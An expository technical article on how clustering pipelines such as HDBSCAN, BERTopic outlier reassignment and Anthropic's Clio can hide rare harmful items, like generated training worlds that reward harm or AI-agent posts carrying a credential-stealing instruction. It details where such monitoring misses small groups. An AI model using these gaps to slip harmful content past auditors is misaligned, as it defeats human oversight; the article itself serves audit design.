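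The hdbscan library also calculates an outlier score called GLOSH (Global-Local Outlier Scores from Hierarchies):

GLOSH(x) = (λ_max − λ_exit(x)) / λ_max,

where λ_max is the highest density that x's own cluster in the condensed tree reaches. A world that leaves early gets a high score, and one that lasts as long as its cluster scores 0. If the 40 have their own branch, all of them last until λ = 10 and score 0. GLOSH finds them as normal as possible because it compares each world with its immediate cluster, and in that cluster every world rewards harm. This is true even if HDBSCAN later merges the branch, since GLOSH uses the tree and ignores the selection.

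When the 40 fall out of the parent instead, they score (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5, which is noticeable but not at the top of the list. An odd but harmless world that left the same parent at λ = 1.2 would score 0.7. If a set has thousands of such worlds, a reviewer who reads the highest scores first may never reach the 40.

In the noise case, the outlier score depends on a loop in version 0.8.27 of McInnes's code that seems intended to raise a cluster's λ_max to the highest value in any cluster below it. But the loop stops at the first row that contains a single world, which in most sets comes almost immediately. If the 300 split at λ = 3 and their two groups last until λ = 6, the 40 get a score of (3 − 2) / 3 ≈ 0.33 instead of (6 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Worlds labeled noise can therefore have quite low outlier scores.

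| Version of the example | Label of the 40 worlds | Strength | GLOSH |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Minimum 15, children selected | Their own cluster | 1.0 | 0 |
| Minimum 50, the 300 stay together | Cluster of 340 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum 50, the 300 split and both groups win | Noise | 0 | 0.33 |
| Minimum 15, cluster of 3,000 selected | Cluster of 3,000 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Minimum 15, ε = 0.6 | Cluster of 340 | 1.0 | 0 |

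The last two rows are the most worrying for an audit because neither number separates the harmful worlds from typical ones. The group still has its own branch in the condensed tree, so the auditor can find it by listing every small branch inside each selected cluster.

The hdbscan library can also score how strongly each world belongs to each selected cluster. These "soft" membership scores help with worlds that fall between two clusters, but there is no score for a group that the selection step dropped. The library's *Frequently Asked Questions* also explain that its prediction function gives new points the labels of existing clusters and doesn't consider new ones. If an auditor clusters the first 100,000 worlds and uses that function for the next 100,000, a harmful type that appears only in the second batch cannot get its own cluster, even if it has thousands of members.

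### What UMAP changes

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, HDBSCAN can do well up to about 50 or 100 dimensions, but its performance can drop significantly beyond that, which is one reason to run UMAP first. HDBSCAN then computes distances and densities from the UMAP layout, so they describe the original embeddings only indirectly.

UMAP starts from a graph that links each item to a fixed number of near neighbours, and setting this number too high can also hide a rare type. Bot and colleagues used up to 250 neighbours when they prepared their datasets. With 250, each of the 40 harmful worlds would have links to more than 200 worlds outside the group. UMAP gives nearer neighbours more weight, so a very tight group might still stand apart, but the outside links make this less likely. With 10 neighbours, all of a harmful world's links could stay inside the group, and UMAP would be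 more likely to place the 40 apart from the other worlds.

*Unveiling Hidden Clustering* chose six neighbours because that number gave the best values on two common quality scores, which measure how compact and well separated the clusters are. This is a reasonable way to choose a clear map, but both scores describe only the clusters that HDBSCAN found. The study's minimum cluster size was 100, so a group of 40 could not form its own cluster, and neither score would show this.

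It's also uncertain what a dense patch in a UMAP layout means. Bot and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, that it marks a part of the neighbour graph that UMAP could not spread out well. They also warn that the reduction adds variability, and point to versions of UMAP that preserve density better. In the worked example, λ = 2 or λ = 10 could therefore change between layouts of the same worlds. An auditor can run UMAP several times with different random seeds and check whether the same worlds stay together. A group that appears in only one run may be an artefact, though for worlds that reward harm, reading a few anyway takes little time.

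### Searching over all minimum sizes

An auditor who doesn't know the right minimum cluster size can try many. *Clustering without clusters* runs HDBSCAN at minimum sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data and records the number of clusters and the share of noise each time. In a set of 100,000, that range would begin at 250 worlds, more than six times the size of the harmful group, so an auditor would have to start far lower.

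Repeated runs can be fast. Bot and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Neto and colleagues that reportedly builds more than 100 cluster trees in about the time HDBSCAN takes to build two. However, the method changes min_samples together with the minimum cluster size, so its coarser trees use core distances that reach outside the rare group.

Bot and colleagues' own algorithm, PLSCAN (Persistent Leaves Spatial Clustering for Applications with Noise), keeps min_samples fixed and finds every minimum size at which the leaf clusters change. It can read these sizes from a single condensed tree, since a larger minimum only prunes branches and doesn't alter the density at which groups separate. For each cluster it records the range of minimum sizes, s_min to s_max, over which the cluster is a leaf. The length of this range is its size persistence:

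p = s_max − s_min.

Take the parent of 340 again, and let PLSCAN start from a minimum of 10. The 40 harmful worlds and the 300 ordinary ones are both leaves for minimum sizes above 10 and up to 40. Above 40 the harmful group no longer counts, so the split disappears and the parent becomes the leaf. It remains one up to 340, if it separated from something larger. The persistences are

- harmful worlds: 40 − 10 = 30
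- ordinary worlds: 40 − 10 = 30
- parent: 340 − 40 = 300

PLSCAN adds up the persistence of all the leaves at each minimum size and by default returns the clustering with the highest total. This branch adds 60 to the total for a clustering that shows the harmful group and 300 to the total for one that does not show it. The rest of the set also affects the choice, but a group of 40 can add at most 40, so the default result may well leave it out.

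*Multi-Resolution Clustering with PLSCAN*, a tutorial for another free library, fast_hdbscan, has a small example with the same outcome. Its 1,200 data points form eight groups of 100 to 200 points, which form three larger groups. PLSCAN finds four layers, with 40, 22, 8 and 3 clusters. The layer with three clusters has the highest score, 1,200, compared with 1,050 for the layer with eight, so the default labels show only the three large groups.

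PLSCAN is useful for an audit because it keeps the other layers. fast_hdbscan also returns a table that links each coarse cluster to the finer ones inside it, so a reviewer can open "warehouse deliveries" and read the names of its parts. The defaults, a starting minimum size of 10 and min_samples of 5, are small enough for a group of 40. However, the finest layer in the demonstration split eight real groups into 40 clusters. For 100,000 worlds, the finest layer could contain thousands of clusters, too many for a person to read all their names in an afternoon.

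On the 17 datasets, PLSCAN averaged an adjusted Rand index of 0.72, against 0.58 for HDBSCAN with excess of mass. Bot and colleagues calculated the index only over points that weren't labelled noise, so labelling difficult points as noise didn't directly lower an algorithm's score. PLSCAN also did worse on some of the datasets, including one about *E. coli*, where it scored 0.49 and HDBSCAN scored 0.69. Bot and colleagues say that a single minimum size for the whole set may suit such data poorly because its clusters differ greatly in size. Sizes also differ extremely in a set with warehouse clusters in the thousands and a harmful type of 40. PLSCAN therefore seems more useful to an auditor for browsing the tree than for replacing the choice of minimum size.

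### The case for noise labels

Putting every world in a cluster, as k-means does, makes it harder for the auditor to judge the common types too. If a fifth of the worlds fit nowhere and the algorithm spreads them over the clusters, a naming model that receives 50 descriptions from an average cluster will get about ten that don't belong. The cluster's name then becomes vaguer or wrong. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026), which clusters economists' writing, gives a similar reason for using HDBSCAN: it can leave some documents weakly assigned or as noise instead of forcing each one into a cluster.

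Noise labels also give an auditor a list of the points that HDBSCAN left unclustered. *A Dynamical Cartography*, for example, reports 55,230 unclassified papers. The auditor can sample such a list, search it for words like "collision" or "injury", or cluster it again. Some pipelines later assign every noise point to its nearest cluster, which removes the list.

The word "noise" can discourage people from looking at the worlds given that label. *Clustering without clusters* warns that a noise label on a piece of a brain recording doesn't mean the recording was electrically noisy. Similarly, a generated world labeled −1 may run perfectly and give clear rewards.

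The *Frequently Asked Questions* advise users with too much noise to lower min_samples. That can help a rare type, because each core distance is then more likely to be measured to a neighbor within the group. But if the minimum cluster size remains above 40, some of the worlds that leave the noise list will join large clusters, possibly including the harmful ones. An auditor who lowers min_samples should also lower min_cluster_size and check which clusters the former noise worlds have joined.

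## Outlier reassignment in a study of an AI-agent social network

The items on a noise list have no topic, so some researchers who want to report each topic's share of a corpus move every outlier into a nearby cluster. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* with more than a million posts and comments from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where almost all the users are AI agents. The same steps would also run on written descriptions of training worlds.

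### BERTopic and the Moltbook corpus

Dube and colleagues collected 361,605 posts and 2,828,465 comments by 47,241 agents over 23 days in January and February 2026. They sorted the English ones with BERTopic, a framework that Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022. They preferred it to topic models built for short texts because the documents vary widely in length. Their version has five steps:

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding of 384 numbers. It reads at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).
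2. A search finds each text's 15 nearest neighbours among the full embeddings.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the 384 numbers to 50, which speeds up the next reduction, and UMAP reduces them to five.
4. HDBSCAN clusters the five-number versions. Dube and colleagues chose separate cluster-size settings for posts and comments because there are far more comments.
5. A word-weighting formula picks out the words and phrases that distinguish each cluster, which BERTopic calls a topic.

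HDBSCAN labeled 49.9% of the English posts (roughly 145,000) and 39.7% of the English comments (roughly 961,000) as outliers. Because there were so many, Dube and colleagues moved each outlier to the topic with the nearest centroid, which is the average position of the topic's members. The average post topic grew from about 183 posts to 365, so about half the posts in a typical topic were ones that HDBSCAN had labeled as outliers.

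### One rare post from start to finish

Dube and colleagues reproduce a Moltbook post reporting that a scan of 286 "skills", the add-ons that agents install, found one that posed as a weather tool and stole credentials. To see where the pipeline would lose a rare item, suppose an agent spends 150 words recommending a weather skill, then tells readers in the last sentence to send their settings file, passwords included, to a web address. If 25 of the 289,658 English posts did this, they would make up about 0.009% of the total.

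The first loss comes before the embedding, when Dube and colleagues delete web addresses from every text because addresses add length but no meaning that a topic model can use. That's sensible for finding topics, but here it removes the part of the text that would contain the passwords. They also limit topic modelling to English. If the agent had written in Portuguese, its post would be among the 71,947 posts, about 20% of the total, that get no topic.

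The embedding then mostly represents weather forecasts and installation advice. In a 300-word post, the last sentence would probably fall beyond the 256-token limit and not affect the embedding.

With a minimum cluster size of, say, 50, HDBSCAN will either absorb the 25 posts into a larger cluster or label them noise. If it labels them noise, they are hard to find but still marked as unusual. A random sample of 1,000 outliers then has about a 16% chance of including at least one of the 25, compared with about 8% for a sample of 1,000 from all English posts.

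After BERTopic reassigns the post, its label no longer shows that it was an outlier. The nearest of the 793 centroids might belong to a topic on installing skills, at a distance of 0.60, while that topic's original members typically lie 0.25 from the centroid. BERTopic still gives the post the same label as an ordinary installation guide, because some centroid is always nearest and Dube and colleagues reassigned every outlier.

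Dube and colleagues measure these distances in the 50 dimensions that PCA produced. They argue that PCA doesn't compromise the meaning, because they had already found each text's neighbours in the full embeddings. This is a good argument for the UMAP step, which uses those neighbours, but reassignment doesn't use them. For posts, the 50 dimensions retain only 59.1% of the variance, and whatever distinguishes 25 posts from ordinary recommendations could easily be in the variance that PCA discarded.

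BERTopic next recalculates the keywords with the reassigned posts included. The weight of a word t in a topic c is

W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / f(t)).

Here tf(t, c) is the share of the topic's words that are t, f(t) is the number of times t occurs across all topics, and A is the average number of words per topic. The logarithm gives more weight to words that are rare overall, but not enough to offset how few the 25 posts are. "Install" might occur 540 times in a topic of 27,000 words and 10,800 times in the whole corpus. If A is also 27,000, the weight of "install" is 0.02 × log(3.5) ≈ 0.025. "Passwords" might occur three times in the topic and 30 times overall, for a weight of 0.00011 × log(901) ≈ 0.00076, about 33 times smaller. A word that rare might not even be eligible, since Dube and colleagues kept a vocabulary of at most 10,000 words and two-word phrases.

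Claude Sonnet 4 then writes a three-to-six-word label for each topic, using the topic's keywords and an excerpt from one representative document. If BERTopic picked that document at random, the hypothetical post would have a 1 in 365 chance of being chosen in a topic of average size. The real chance is probably lower, because a representative document is meant to be typical.

### Merging 793 topics into nine

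Dube and colleagues merged the 793 post topics into nine macro-topics and the 3,142 comment topics into 48. They used Ward clustering, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose merger adds the least variation within groups. It compares topics by their word weights, so a single post affects the result only through its small contribution to those weights. The nine post macro-topics average about 32,000 posts each, so even if all 25 harmful posts were in one of average size, they would make up only about 0.08% of it.

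They tried every number of macro-topics from 5 to 50 and chose the one with the best silhouette score. For one item, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The averages were 0.130 for the nine post groups and 0.160 for the 48 comment groups. Nine was therefore the best number in the range, but the score is weak evidence that Moltbook's posts naturally form nine groups.

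Merging the finer topics into nine macro-topics did less damage than reassigning outliers, because Dube and colleagues also kept the finer topics and used them for much of their analysis. Some of those topics have names that would interest an auditor, such as "Prompt Injection Security Attacks", and a reader who saw only the macro-topics would probably miss them.

A rare comment could also be reassigned to a topic classed as low in substance. Dube and colleagues give this label to 1,916 of the 3,142 comment topics, for example because they consist of generic praise or promotion. Each comment takes its topic's label, so about 1.35 million comments, or 56% of those in English, count as low in substance. If the centroid nearest to a comment about stealing passwords belongs to one of these topics, the comment gets the same label and drops out of every analysis of substantive comments.

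### Reassignment by nearest neighbours

Moving outliers to the nearest centroid works poorly when topics have irregular shapes. An outlier at the edge of a long, thin topic may be closer to the centre of a different one. In *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings*, Sampaio and Maxcici (2025) instead use a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. They train it on the documents that HDBSCAN assigned to clusters, and it gives each outlier the most common label among its k closest labelled documents. If HDBSCAN supplies membership strengths, these can serve as weights in training.

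The nearest-neighbour classifier follows the shape of a topic better, but it doesn't help with the 25 harmful posts. Each one's closest neighbours may well be the other 24, but those are excluded because the classifier trains only on documents that HDBSCAN clustered. With k set to 5, the nearest clustered posts might be three about installing skills and two about weather data, so the harmful post would be assigned to the installation topic. Neither method can create a new topic for a group of outliers that resemble each other.

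Sampaio and Maxcici consider the absence of noise an advantage for companies that must assign every document they process to a cluster. They also hope that clustering documents by template (the layout of a form) will reveal new templates early. These aims can conflict, because the first few documents with a new template are likely to be outliers, and the classifier would give them an old template's label.

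Their test on 250 scanned Mexican death certificates shows that a clustering can score well despite this problem. The certificates had nine templates, but with embeddings from the Donut model, HDBSCAN and the classifier produced only five clusters, so at least four templates had no cluster of their own. The adjusted Rand index was still 0.97, presumably because a few common templates dominate it. DBSCAN, an older, related algorithm, found 11 clusters in the same embeddings and left 4% of the certificates as noise. Its adjusted Rand index was slightly lower (0.94), but its homogeneity, the degree to which each cluster contains only one template, was higher (0.93 against 0.85). Homogeneity probably matters more to someone looking for an unusual template.

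In another test, Sampaio and Maxcici added folds, shadows and other damage to 10,000 synthetic invoices with 50 templates. For seven of the eight embedding models, HDBSCAN and the classifier then produced only two or three clusters, with an adjusted Rand index of about 0. Every document still had a cluster, so the final noise rate was 0%, and an auditor who checked only that rate would have missed the failure. Sampaio and Maxcici blame the embeddings more than the clustering method, which seems right.

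### A coarse map with few outliers

HDBSCAN can also produce a low outlier count without reassignment. For *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 270,929 Reddit posts and comments about AI in education. They ran BERTopic with the same embedding model as Dube and colleagues, and again set UMAP to 15 neighbours and five dimensions. The minimum cluster size was 541, about 0.2% of the corpus.

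Yüce and colleagues requested 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 topics in turn. Five of the six runs gave identical results, with six clusters, of which five counted as topics once the outliers were set aside. BERTopic applies the requested number by merging topics after HDBSCAN has finished, so requesting 15 can't split five topics into more. The run with 12 requested topics produced 12 clusters and 11 usable topics, which Yüce and colleagues describe as a second stable state. But the requested number shouldn't change what HDBSCAN finds, so something else probably differed in that run.

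| Corpus | Outliers | Share | Topics | Average topic without outliers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moltbook posts | about 144,500 | 49.9% | 793 | 183 |
| Moltbook comments | about 961,000 | 39.7% | 3,142 | 464 |
| Reddit, five runs | 3,956 | 1.5% | 5 | about 53,400 |
| Reddit, one run | 14,015 | 5.2% | 11 | about 23,400 |

The Reddit shares are calculated as if all 270,929 documents were clustered. Yüce and colleagues removed short documents, and an appendix gives conflicting counts of how many were left. With the lowest count, 209,623, the shares would be 1.9% and 6.7%, still far below Moltbook's.

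The five-topic map has the fewest outliers in the table, but it is the least useful for finding rare cases. Forty unusual documents in an average topic would be outnumbered more than 1,300 to one. Its topics are also very broad and include practical uses of AI, careers, and general discussion. The 11-topic run left more than three times as many outliers, but its topics were much more detailed. One was about the overuse of dashes as a sign of AI writing, and another was about law degrees, because "LLM" also stands for Master of Laws.

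Even fairly large groups can disappear from the coarse map. Yüce and colleagues did their main analysis with latent Dirichlet allocation, an older method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together. It identified a theme on healthcare and medical education with 0.4% of the relevant documents, or about 1,000, which is nearly twice the minimum cluster size. The 11-topic run has a matching topic, but none of the five topics in the other runs is specifically about healthcare.

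The minimum size probably contributed to this, especially if Yüce and colleagues left min_samples at its default, which would make it 541 too. Setting the minimum at one five-hundredth of the corpus also means that a type making up less than 0.2% of the documents can't form a cluster, however much data is collected. A type with a share of 0.04% has 40 members in a corpus of 100,000, where the minimum is 200, and 400 members in a corpus of a million, where the minimum is 2,000.

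None of this undermines the main findings of Yüce and colleagues. They used BERTopic only to check whether a second method would find the same broad themes, and they concluded that it couldn't help them choose the number of topics. But an audit should report the outlier share alongside the number of topics and their sizes.

### Where reassignment helps

Reassigning outliers can give a better estimate of how common each topic is than dropping them. HDBSCAN tends to cluster repetitive texts and reject varied ones, so the texts it clusters aren't a fair sample. For example, if a corpus had 20,000 posts about token prices, most of them nearly identical, and 20,000 about philosophy, HDBSCAN might cluster 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. A researcher who dropped the outliers would count 18,000 posts against 6,000 and conclude that token prices were three times as popular as philosophy.

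If reassignment puts 80% of the outliers in the right topic and 20% in the other, the counts become

- token prices: 18,000 + 1,600 + 2,800 = 22,400
- philosophy: 6,000 + 11,200 + 400 = 17,600

The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.3, much closer to the true value of 1, even though 3,200 posts have the wrong label, because errors like these partly cancel out in a total. A wrong label can still keep someone from finding a particular post.

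The example assumes that every outlier belongs to one of the existing topics. If many belong to none, reassignment inflates the nearest topics. Dube and colleagues report that topics in which agents discuss themselves make up about a tenth of the post topics but contain about a fifth of the posts. Half the posts got their topic by reassignment, so that fifth is roughly the average of the share among clustered posts and the share among reassigned posts. Both shares could be 20%, or they could be 10% and 30% respectively. The second case would give more reason for doubt, because reassignment might be putting posts that fit nowhere else into broad topics about identity or memory. Reporting the two shares separately would show which case is closer to the truth.

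### A record that makes reassignment reversible

Researchers can keep HDBSCAN's original labels and the reassigned labels in separate columns, using the original labels to search the outliers during an audit and the reassigned ones to calculate complete topic shares. Rerunning the pipeline later may not reproduce the original labels, because UMAP's layout can change between runs.

For each item, the record should contain

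- the original label, including −1 for noise
- the reassigned topic and the distance to its centroid
- the second-nearest topic and the distance to that centroid
- the number of the fine topic, kept alongside any macro-topic

The last entry also makes merging reversible. Storing the two distances and three topic numbers at four bytes each takes 20 bytes per item, or less than 50 megabytes for all 2.4 million English comments.

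The distances help an auditor decide which reassigned items to read first. Raw distances can mislead because some topics are more spread out than others, so she can divide each one by the typical distance of the topic's original members:

r = d / (median distance of the original members).

For the hypothetical weather post, r is 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4. In a looser topic with a median distance of 0.50, the same raw distance would give an r of 1.2. The two distances also show when an item lies almost midway between two topics, which suggests its new label is close to arbitrary.

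The centroids in these calculations should be computed before the reassignment. If a topic takes in 182 outliers that lie mostly to one side of it, recalculating the centroid moves it towards them and makes them appear more typical than they were. The added outliers can also skew the topic's keywords, so an auditor may want to name each topic from its original members only.

A high r indicates unusual text rather than harm, and a harmful post written like an ordinary installation guide could have an r close to 1. The record also can't be used to recover text that the researchers removed before embedding, so a reviewer would need the original post, with its web address intact, to see where the weather post was sending the passwords.

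## Clio's k-means clusters and minimum counts

Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models, has no outliers to reassign, because k-means puts every conversation in a cluster. It is probably the best-documented pipeline of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published its prompts, models, costs and test results in *Clio*. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights (*Enabling independent research*, 2026).

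Clio has five main steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences. Tamkin and colleagues call each question a facet.
2. An embedding model turns the answer into 768 numbers.
3. K-means sorts the embeddings into clusters.
4. A larger Claude model names and describes each cluster from a sample of its members.
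5. The same model sorts the clusters into broader groups, and those into broader groups again.

For research, Clio also removes clusters that are too small and clusters whose descriptions contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81, including $45 for the first step. An auditor could run the same steps on descriptions of generated worlds. Long code would raise the cost, but the auditor could probably still afford to process the whole set.

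### Why k-means has no noise label

K-means needs a number of clusters, k, which the analyst chooses, and k provisional centres. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This makes the following sum smaller with each round:

J = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖².

Here x is an item's embedding and c(x) is the centre of its cluster. K-means assigns every item to its nearest centre, so it never labels an item as noise. The 40 harmful worlds in a set of 100,000 therefore either get a centre of their own or join clusters of other worlds.

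Giving a small group its own centre usually does little to reduce J. Splitting a cluster into parts with n₁ and n₂ members lowers J by

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × D²,

where D is the distance between the average positions of the two parts. With k = 200, the average cluster has 500 worlds. If five of them are harmful, a separate centre for those five lowers J by about 5D². Using that centre to divide another cluster into two halves of 250, a distance d apart, would lower J by 125d². The harmful worlds are the better use of a centre only if D is more than five times d. That's unlikely if their descriptions differ from the others by one sentence about the reward.

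If all 40 are in the same cluster of 500, giving them a separate centre lowers J by about 37D², so D only has to be about 1.8 times d. K-means is therefore much more likely to absorb a rare type that is spread over warehouses, streets and hospitals than one with a single setting.

The result also depends on the starting centres, because k-means can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. If an auditor draws 200 starting centres at random from the worlds, the chance that at least one is a harmful world is about 8%. With 2,500 centres the chance is about 64%, and the average cluster has only 40 worlds. A starting centre inside the harmful group doesn't guarantee that the group gets its own cluster. A larger k and several runs with different starting centres should both help, but with 2,500 clusters the auditor has 2,500 names to read for each run.

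Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset and sometimes use many thousands of clusters. They don't publish the exact values of k, because someone could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity is probably possible before it shows up as a separate cluster. This implies that groups below some size usually don't get their own cluster, though outsiders can't tell what that size is.

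Clio reports trying other clustering methods and finding that k-means works surprisingly well, because conversation types blend into one another instead of forming separate groups. That is a good reason to use k-means for common types. Clio also clusters on all 768 numbers in each embedding and uses UMAP only to draw the map, so rare features aren't lost to dimension reduction before clustering. An auditor can still record each world's distance from its cluster's centre and read the farthest worlds first, but a harmful world that closely resembles an ordinary delivery task won't be among them.

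### Naming a cluster from 50 summaries

Tamkin and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 random summaries from inside each cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre. They ask the model for a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of at most ten words. The name should fit most of the cluster's summaries and distinguish them from the ones outside.

Suppose five of a cluster's 500 worlds are harmful. The chance that the sample of 50 misses all five is

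(450/500) × (449/499) × (448/498) × (447/497) × (446/496) ≈ 0.59.

The sample therefore includes at least one about 41% of the time, and two or more about 8% of the time. Other cluster sizes give quite different results:

| Worlds in cluster | Harmful worlds | Chance that the sample includes one | Average number in sample |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5 | 97% | 2.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 41% | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 8% | 0.08 |
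| 500 | 40 | 99% | 4 |

Even in the last row, where the sample almost certainly includes a harmful world, 46 of the 50 summaries would typically describe ordinary deliveries. Tamkin and colleagues ask for a name that reflects most of the statements "rather than reflecting only one or two", so a name can leave out the harm and still follow their instructions.

The 50 outside summaries normally make cluster names more precise, but they can make this one less precise. If the neighbouring clusters also contain a few harmful worlds, some may appear among the outside summaries. Rewarding harm then no longer distinguishes this cluster from its neighbours, so the model is even more likely to leave it out of the name.

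However, Claude may mention a rare harm even when the instructions don't require it. Tamkin and colleagues also tell the model not to hesitate to describe harmful topics specifically. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster labels tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations, so a label can sound worse than the typical member. This bias makes it harder to estimate how common misuse is, but it could be useful in an audit. It can't help when the sample contains no harmful world, and it takes up reviewers' time by giving some harmless clusters alarming names.

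An auditor could ask the naming model for each cluster's exceptions as well as its name. If the 40 harmful worlds are spread evenly over eight clusters of 500, the model reads four of them on average while naming those clusters, and has about a 99% chance of reading at least one. All eight names may still be about deliveries or traffic, but asking the model to list any summary that describes a reward for damage could bring those four to a reviewer. Recall would then be about 10%, compared with 1% for a random sample of 1,000 worlds, provided the summaries mention the reward and the model lists them.

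### From a thousand clusters to ten

A list of a thousand cluster names is hard to read, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It embeds each cluster's name and description and uses k-means again to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best category and then renames the categories to match their contents.

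The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)),

where L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, ten top categories and three levels, the factor is 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories. Claude may propose somewhat more or fewer.

From this point on, Claude works only with names and descriptions, so it can't restore a detail that the base cluster's label left out. Even an accurately named cluster can be hard to find from the top of the hierarchy, because Claude has to choose a parent for it even when none fits well. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, questions about metaphysics and fine-tuning a language model both end up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A cluster called "reward for hitting pedestrians" could similarly end up under "navigate urban environments".

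Tamkin and colleagues reduce this risk by telling Claude to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Analysts can also open any category and read the names inside it. For finding rare types, though, the base names are a better starting point than the top level.

### Minimum numbers of accounts and conversations

In research runs, Clio keeps a cluster only if it has enough conversations and enough distinct accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't give either number. With hypothetical minimums of 50 conversations and 20 accounts, Clio would remove both a cluster of 300 conversations from three accounts and one of 40 conversations from 40 accounts.

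Anthropic's shorter announcement of the tool, *Clio* (2024), explains that the minimum counts hide rare topics on purpose to protect users' privacy. In one privacy test, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. Formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free-text descriptions, so Tamkin and colleagues combine minimum counts with other safeguards.

Generated worlds have no accounts to count, so an auditor who adapts Clio might instead count the prompts or templates behind each cluster. But a single faulty template could plausibly have produced all 40 harmful worlds, and a cluster of those worlds would then fail a minimum of even two templates.

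Anthropic has used minimum counts in later studies too. For *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first Economic Index paper, researchers clustered about 2.8 million conversations and applied what they call "quantitative privacy requirements". Before clustering, they removed every conversation that Anthropic's safety systems had judged abusive or harmful. This filter makes sense in a study of work, but changing the minimums could not recover the conversations it removed.

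A copy of the index's data notes on the website Baselight lists minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state. These minimums apply to regions, not clusters. In the same notes, the label "not_classified" covers both data withheld for privacy and data the researchers couldn't classify, so users of the table can't tell how much was withheld.

Rare types can together make up most of a dataset. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. If the other tasks make up the rest, they average about 0.025% each, which is less than the harmful worlds' 0.04% share. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a task of average size would have about 25, so a minimum of 50 would remove it.

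Dividing the data more finely makes this worse. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) tracks how common some types of request are at each hour of the day. A type with 480 conversations a day averages 20 an hour, so it would meet a minimum of 50 for the day but fall short in most hours. Anthropic says in the August 2026 appendix that it also suppresses any intersection between clusters that has too few users.

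The appendix describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic says it drops some clusters that fall below the minimums and merges others, so a published cluster may combine distinct activities. Merging can therefore hide a rare case inside a larger cluster. If 40 harmful worlds are merged with 30 about stacking shelves, the resulting cluster of 70 passes a minimum of 50, and its name may well be about warehouse work.

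Dropping a cluster leaves a gap in the totals, but merging it into another cluster does not. If 100,000 worlds go into k-means and the published clusters add up to 98,700, an auditor can see that 1,300 worlds were suppressed and follow up. Anthropic gives a similar example with fixed categories, in which 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration.

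The minimums are likely to rise. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in future studies. That seems reasonable for protecting privacy, but it will also hide more small groups.

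Anthropic's staff also redacted or removed some clusters by hand before sharing the results, including some that described how users got around safeguards. This affected between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, covering between 3.0% and 4.3% of conversations. Each time, the staff briefly told the researchers why. An auditor who has to withhold clusters could also give brief reasons, so that readers know where the results are incomplete.

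### What the accuracy tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial chats with known topics. They generated 19,476 ordinary chats in 20 categories and 19,488 concerning ones in 18 categories, such as requests for advice on academic cheating. Clio summarised the chats and formed the base clusters on its own. Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the known categories, and a chat counted as correct if its cluster's category matched its own. Accuracy was 94% for the ordinary chats and 84% for the concerning ones.

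These are good results for common topics, but they don't show whether Clio can find rare ones. Each category contains about a thousand chats on average, roughly 5% of the data. A type that made up 0.04% of the data would have eight chats. Losing all eight would lower accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points, too little to change a score reported as 94%.

Claude also received the correct list of categories. In a real audit, nobody can supply a category for a type they don't know about. The test data included more specific subcategories, but a chat is scored as correct even if its base cluster mixes several of them.

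Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score on concerning chats partly to Claude's reluctance to write or process such material, which they think also made the artificial chats worse. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Both explanations are plausible, so the 84% may understate how well Clio handles real misuse, but neither makes the test more informative about rare misuse.

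In another test, Clio built the whole hierarchy without the known categories. It put many chats about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which Tamkin and colleagues call valid but suboptimal. An unhelpful label like this can hide much of a topic with hundreds of chats, so it could easily hide a group of eight.

Reviewers also checked 5,904 of Clio's cluster assignments by hand, across 183 clusters. They found that 99% of titles were accurate for random conversations and 96% for conversations flagged by safety systems. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. In a cluster of 500, that would be 15, three times the number of harmful worlds in the example. A reviewer could also correctly rate the title "warehouse deliveries" as accurate when 495 of the 500 worlds are only about warehouse deliveries and the other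 five are harmful.

A separate check of 200 summaries was more encouraging for rare harms. Reviewers judged 96% accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests, but the model usually kept the more harmful ones. A harmful reward in a generated world may be less obvious than a harmful request in a chat, especially if it is a single uncommented line of code, so the check would be worth repeating on worlds.

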